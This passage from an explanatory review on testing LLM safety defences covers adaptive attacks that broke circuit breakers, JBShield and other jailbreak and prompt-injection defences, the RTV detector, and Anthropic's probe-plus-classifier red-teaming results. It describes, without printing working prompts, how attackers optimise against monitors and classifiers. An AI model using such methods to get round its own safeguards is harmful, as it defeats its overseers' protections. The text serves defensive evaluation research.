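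The formula for $p_{\max}$ applies to families as well as attempts. It gives the earlier estimate that a defence which stopped ten randomly drawn families could still fail on 26% of all families. Reducing that figure to 5% would take 59 families, far more than anyone has identified if variants of the same idea count as one. Larger samples within each family wouldn't lower it, because they only make the results for those ten more precise.

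No test of this kind samples attack families at random. Researchers test attacks that others have published, often because the code is available, and defence developers know those attacks too.

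## Testing against attackers who know the defence

For the fourth reading of the claim, adaptive robustness, what counts is the best attack available to an informed attacker:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{adaptive}} = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{ASR}(a)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ contains every attack that someone with a given level of access, knowledge and budget could carry out. A fixed set of attacks covers only part of $\mathcal{A}$, so the highest ASR in the set is a lower limit on the true value. If ten known attacks each succeed at most 5% of the time, the adaptive ASR could still be 100%.

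Nasr and colleagues showed how large this gap can be by attacking 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, choosing for each the method they expected to work best. Most of the original papers had reported ASRs near zero, but most of the new attacks had ASRs above 90%. Two defences that add instructions or markers to the prompt had ASRs as low as 1% against a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% against an adaptive search. The ASR for MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. Even PIGuard, the most resistant of four text detectors, had an ASR of 71%. Most of the 12 defences act on text, but they also include circuit breakers.

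### What a fair test has to specify

**Access.** Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the model.

| Access | What the attacker can use | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Parameters, internal states and gradients | A model with public weights |
| Output scores | Replies and the probabilities of possible next tokens | A service that returns these probabilities |
| Text only | Replies | An ordinary chat service |

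For a detector, the tester should also say whether the attacker sees its score, only its decision, or neither. An attacker who sees the score can tell whether a failed attempt came close, which makes a search much easier. Nasr and colleagues used both the score and the decision in their search for ways past the text detectors.

Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, because secrets leak and attackers can guess. The attack success rate against MELON, a defence against prompt injection that relies on a hidden check, was 76% when the attacker did not know about the check and 95% when the attacker knew the paper and the code. A company can publish the design of a probe but keep its weights secret, so a tester should report results both for attackers who know the weights and for attackers who know only the design.

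GCG in its usual form makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries for one short suffix. A test that stops much earlier may find nothing because the search hasn't finished. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computation because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much computation that takes. In their view, a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of processors isn't secure in the way good encryption is.

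Someone deciding whether to deploy a defence does need to know the cost, so the tester should report success at several levels of effort. In this invented example, each figure is the share of harmful requests for which the attacker has found a working prompt:

| Queries spent on each request | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 60% |

Reporting only the result at the largest budget would make the two defences look equally good, although A is far more useful against casual attackers. When humans do the testing, the results should include the hours they spent as well as the number of queries.

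Gradient-based searches for text are still unreliable, so their failure is little evidence that a defence works. Nasr and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes prompts, receives a score for each, and learns to propose better ones. Another method kept the most successful prompts and used a language model to vary them.

They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time. This comparison favours the participants, because a scenario counted as broken if any of them broke it. It still shows that a defence can survive a good automated search and fail against people.

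**The test needs a judge that the attack can't exploit.** A search guided by an automated judge may find harmless replies that the judge wrongly marks as harmful, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. Testers with larger samples could guide the search with one judge and score the results with another.

### The dispute over embedding attacks

Research on image classifiers provides a simple check on whether an attack is strong enough. An attacker who can change an image's pixels without limit can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so the attack should succeed every time. If it doesn't, the attack's search is most likely faulty.

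The nearest equivalent for a language model is an attack that freely optimises the vectors fed into the first layer. Zou and colleagues reported low success rates for this attack against models with RR. Schwinn and Geisler considered those rates suspicious and repeated the test in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) with a few changes, which they did not tune.

| Attack on the input vectors | Mistral with RR | Llama 3 with RR |
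|---|---|---|
| Original test | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Improved search | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Improved search, 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

The middle row is the fairest comparison with the original test, because the attacker used a better search but still had only one reply per request. In the last row, an attack counted as successful if any of 20 replies was harmful. If each reply had an independent 20% chance of being harmful, about 99% of requests would produce at least one harmful reply. RR could therefore still have made individual replies less likely to be harmful, despite the 100% success rate.

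Using 20 replies also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 replies that the judge had marked as harmful and found one that was harmless, though other replies to the same request were harmful. Among 20 replies marked as harmless, they found three that were harmful. The high rates are therefore unlikely to come from the judge marking harmless replies as harmful.

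The same attack also reached 100% on three models without RR, so the vulnerability is not specific to circuit breakers. By this measure, RR offered no visible protection from an attacker with 20 tries.

The attack requires the model's weights, so it is unrealistic against a proprietary model, as Schwinn and Geisler agree and Zou and colleagues had said from the start. This is a good reason not to treat 100% as an estimate of the risk to a hosted service. However, Zou and colleagues also presented such attacks as "proxies for worst-case assumptions about attacker capabilities" and used the low ASRs as evidence of robustness, so the corrected rates have to count against RR.

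The result also bears on the theory behind RR, because it shows that RR made harmful content harder to reach but left the model able to produce it. The attack was designed only to make the model begin with a compliant phrase, so the harmful content that followed came from the model itself. The comparison with image classifiers is imperfect, because a language model that really had lost the ability to produce harmful answers could resist even an unlimited attack. For such a model, a low ASR would have been correct and a sign that RR had removed the hazard.

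### Text attacks on circuit breakers

The embedding attacks don't show whether ordinary text can do the same. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a critique written days after the release of the models with RR, argued that the original tests were narrow because they relied on attacks that try to make the model open its reply in a particular way, such as by announcing that instructions will follow. That describes optimised attacks such as GCG, but not the human-written jailbreaks in those tests. The critique found the model moderately vulnerable to attacks that aimed for a different opening.

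The critique found the model highly vulnerable to another attack, which used the model's internal activations to guide the search for prompts. This attack worked even when the prompts had to read fluently. An attacker needs the model's weights to run the search, but the resulting prompts are ordinary text. The summary of the critique gives no success rates for either attack, so the critique is mainly useful as a warning about test design. If every optimised attack in a test has the same target, the test may measure only how well the defence blocks attacks with that target.

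The clearest figure is still the 100% attack success rate that Nasr and colleagues reached against circuit breakers on HarmBench, using a reinforcement-learning attack. Because this attack produces prompts, defenders can't dismiss it by arguing that no text could put the model in such a state. The result shows that a well-resourced search can find working prompts, but it doesn't show how long an ordinary attacker would need.

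Nasr and colleagues compare the failure to that of image classifiers trained on a fixed set of attacks, but the comparison doesn't fit RR well, because RR did not train on attacks. The new prompts may have led to representations outside the region RR had changed, or RR may have disrupted the right representations too weakly. A high ASR is consistent with both explanations, but the fixed-reply test described earlier would help distinguish them.

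### JBShield under attack

JBShield's developers tested it with an adaptive attack, a version of GCG modified to weaken the toxic concept and strengthen the jailbreak concept, and reported an ASR of 0% on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar designed a new attack that reached an ASR of up to 53.4% against the detector on the same model. The average over five settings was 46.2%.

In every setting, JBShield detected the jailbreak concept in all the new prompts but the toxic concept in at most 1.1% of them. Since it flags a prompt only when it detects both concepts, it let almost all of them through. About half of the attacks still failed, apparently because the model's replies were not harmful.

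The percentages exclude requests for which the search produced no candidate prompt. The 53.4% is 47 successes out of 88 candidates, so the success rate over all 100 requests was 47%. Testers should count the failed searches, because the attack failed on those requests too. This small correction doesn't change the conclusion here.

JBShield's second component, which steers the model towards refusal, reduced ASR to between 23.5% and 30.7%. Derya and Sunar also recalibrated the detector with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt and reran the attack each time. ASR ranged from 43.6% to 64.1% and did not fall steadily as the number of examples grew, so the weakness seems to come from the design rather than an unlucky choice of examples.

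The original 0% came from an attack that JBShield's own developers devised. Developers know their defence best, but one failed attempt to break it is little evidence that it can stop attacks they did not think of. An independent team should also try, with enough time to revise its attack after early failures. Derya and Sunar found a successful attack only after simpler versions had failed to work consistently.

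### The replacement

Derya and Sunar then proposed a detector of their own, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely a prompt's representations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five token positions, which gives 15 numbers. From 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts, RTV learns how these numbers normally vary within each group. It needs no jailbreak examples. The score of a new prompt $x$ is its distance from the nearer group:

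$$M(x) = \min\bigl(d_{\text{harmless}}(x),\ d_{\text{harmful}}(x)\bigr)$$

The distances are Mahalanobis distances, which account for how widely each group is spread and how its numbers vary together. With only one number per prompt, the distance is how many standard deviations the prompt is from the group's average. Suppose harmless prompts average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and harmful ones average −0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A jailbreak at 0 would be four standard deviations from the harmless average and three from the harmful one, so its score would be 3. RTV flags prompts with unusually high scores. A plain harmful request gets a low score because it resembles the harmful group, and RTV leaves the model to refuse it.

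RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield at a 5% false positive rate, and 81.1% of them at 1%. Derya and Sunar then designed two attacks that used full knowledge of RTV, including its threshold. The stronger attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. With a sample of 100, its true success rate could reasonably lie between about 3% and 14%.

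They attribute the low rate to a conflict between the attacker's two goals. To suppress refusal, an attack must change the alignment that RTV measures, but to avoid detection it must keep that alignment close to that of a harmless prompt. The searches got the model to comply on about 95% of requests but rarely did so undetected. This conflict is a plausible reason to expect some lasting protection against attacks that work by suppressing refusal.

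The 7% has the same weakness as JBShield's original 0%, because RTV's designers also ran the attacks on it. They used one model, stopped each search after 600 steps, and did not test attacks on the input vectors. Successful searches took 181 steps on average, which suggests that running the same search for longer would add few successes, but a differently designed search might do better. Earlier work by Bailey and colleagues, which Derya and Sunar cite, showed that attackers can also optimise against monitors of internal activations.

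An attacker who knows RTV also does not need a suffix. The next table shows how often each detector caught nine standard attacks on Llama 3 8B, with 50 prompts for each.

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| SAA (template and optimised suffix) | 100% | 100% |
| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 97% | 100% |
| Puzzler (indirect clues) | 99% | 100% |
| Translation into Zulu | 99% | 100% |
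| Base64 encoding | 97% | 100% |
| Jailbreaks collected from users | 91% | 96% |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN (optimised template) | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR (rewording) | 77% | 58% |

RTV missed 42% of the PAIR prompts, although PAIR was not designed to evade it. In Zou and colleagues' tests, PAIR had an ASR of 18.7% against the undefended Llama 3 model. If RTV also missed 42% of the successful prompts, PAIR's ASR against RTV would be about 8%, slightly higher than the ASR of the best attack designed to defeat RTV. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different requests and judges. Even so, it shows why an adaptive test should include ordinary attacks, because an informed attacker will use one if it works better.

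### What a break refutes

A successful adaptive attack shows that a defence lacks adaptive robustness against attackers with the same access and budget, but the defence may still work against held-out attacks. An adaptive attack reached 100% ASR against circuit breakers, but RR's good results against attacks such as human-written jailbreaks still hold.

However, the two readings are less separate than they appear in this reply. Derya and Sunar's attack is an optimised suffix, so it belongs to the same family as GCG. JBShield caught 98% of ordinary GCG prompts but almost none of the new ones, which the attackers found by searching within that family while taking the defence into account.

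An interception rate for a family of attacks therefore applies only to attackers who search in a particular way and with a particular amount of effort. Anyone reporting that "the defence stops 90% of suffix attacks" should specify whether the attackers optimised their suffixes against the undefended model or the defended one. Otherwise, readers are likely to assume that a result about known prompts holds for the whole family. If the report makes this clear, its result on held-out prompts can remain valid even if an adaptive attack breaks the defence.

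### Human testing of deployed probes

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Companies now use probes on activations in deployed systems, where outsiders can interact with the model only through text and developers can combine several defences. But Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* acknowledges that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

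Anthropic has published a longer human test of the earlier system described in its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which used classifiers that read text. A prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many harmful questions, but it refused too many harmless requests. An updated version increased refusals by only 0.38%. According to Anthropic, participants in a public bounty programme found one universal jailbreak, and the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

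Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, added a linear probe that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each conversation. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language-model classifier examines the exchange too. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0. If an attacker lowers the probe's score to −2 but the classifier's score is 3, the final score is 0.25 and the system still refuses. But the classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe passes on, so an attack that keeps the probe's score low enough avoids both. This should be difficult, because the probe's threshold is low enough that it passes on about 5.5% of ordinary traffic.

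Human testers tried to get the protected model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used the model through an interface, had sample questions with marking criteria, and could earn up to $35,000. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. The table compares the new system with three others that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

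| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

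Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe. The one vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, because no attack got the model to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. But their footnote defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions. The vulnerability would count as universal by that definition, because it got the model to answer at least six of the eight.

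In a month of real traffic, on which the system ran without blocking anything, it would have refused only about 500 queries per million. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the false positive rate is at most 0.05%. The rate is probably higher for scientists, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

The evidence that the new system is more robust than the others is weaker. At the rate found for the oldest system, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing no more than one. At the rate for the two-classifier system, that chance would be 48%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, although one tester may make thousands of similar ones, so the real uncertainty is larger. The questions, rewards and protected models also changed between some of the tests.

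A bounty programme can also miss attacks that specialists find. Its participants found no attack that made the two-classifier system answer all eight questions at the required level, but expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues do not report a comparable break of the system with the probe. In their published protocol, they also do not mention giving testers a description of the classifiers, which Nasr and colleagues recommend for company tests.

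Because the final system combines a probe with a classifier, its results can't show how robust the probe is alone. In a separate experiment that comes closer to measuring this, Cunningham and colleagues scored a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 against about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of harmless real-user prompts. The version that used every layer had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, and versions that used fewer layers did worse. The probe's mistakes and a text classifier's also overlapped less than those of two text classifiers. This is a good reason to combine a probe with a text classifier, because a prompt that gets past one is less likely to get past the other.

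These exchanges came from testers whose work wasn't used to train the classifiers, but the same families of attack may still have appeared in the training data, because different people can use the same methods. The testers also weren't trying to evade this probe. An attack counted as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point in the reply, even after some harmful content had appeared, so the 1.4% figure may be too low.

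The strongest practical argument for such systems is that breaking them takes a lot of work. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 1,736 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, which would deter most people. It might not deter a well-funded group, particularly since the successful tester needed only 30 hours. Getting past a defence can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks on the older text classifiers to a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49.0% with the other. An attacker relying on those answers would have to work out which were wrong, but the difference between the two results suggests that better attacks could preserve more of the model's ability.
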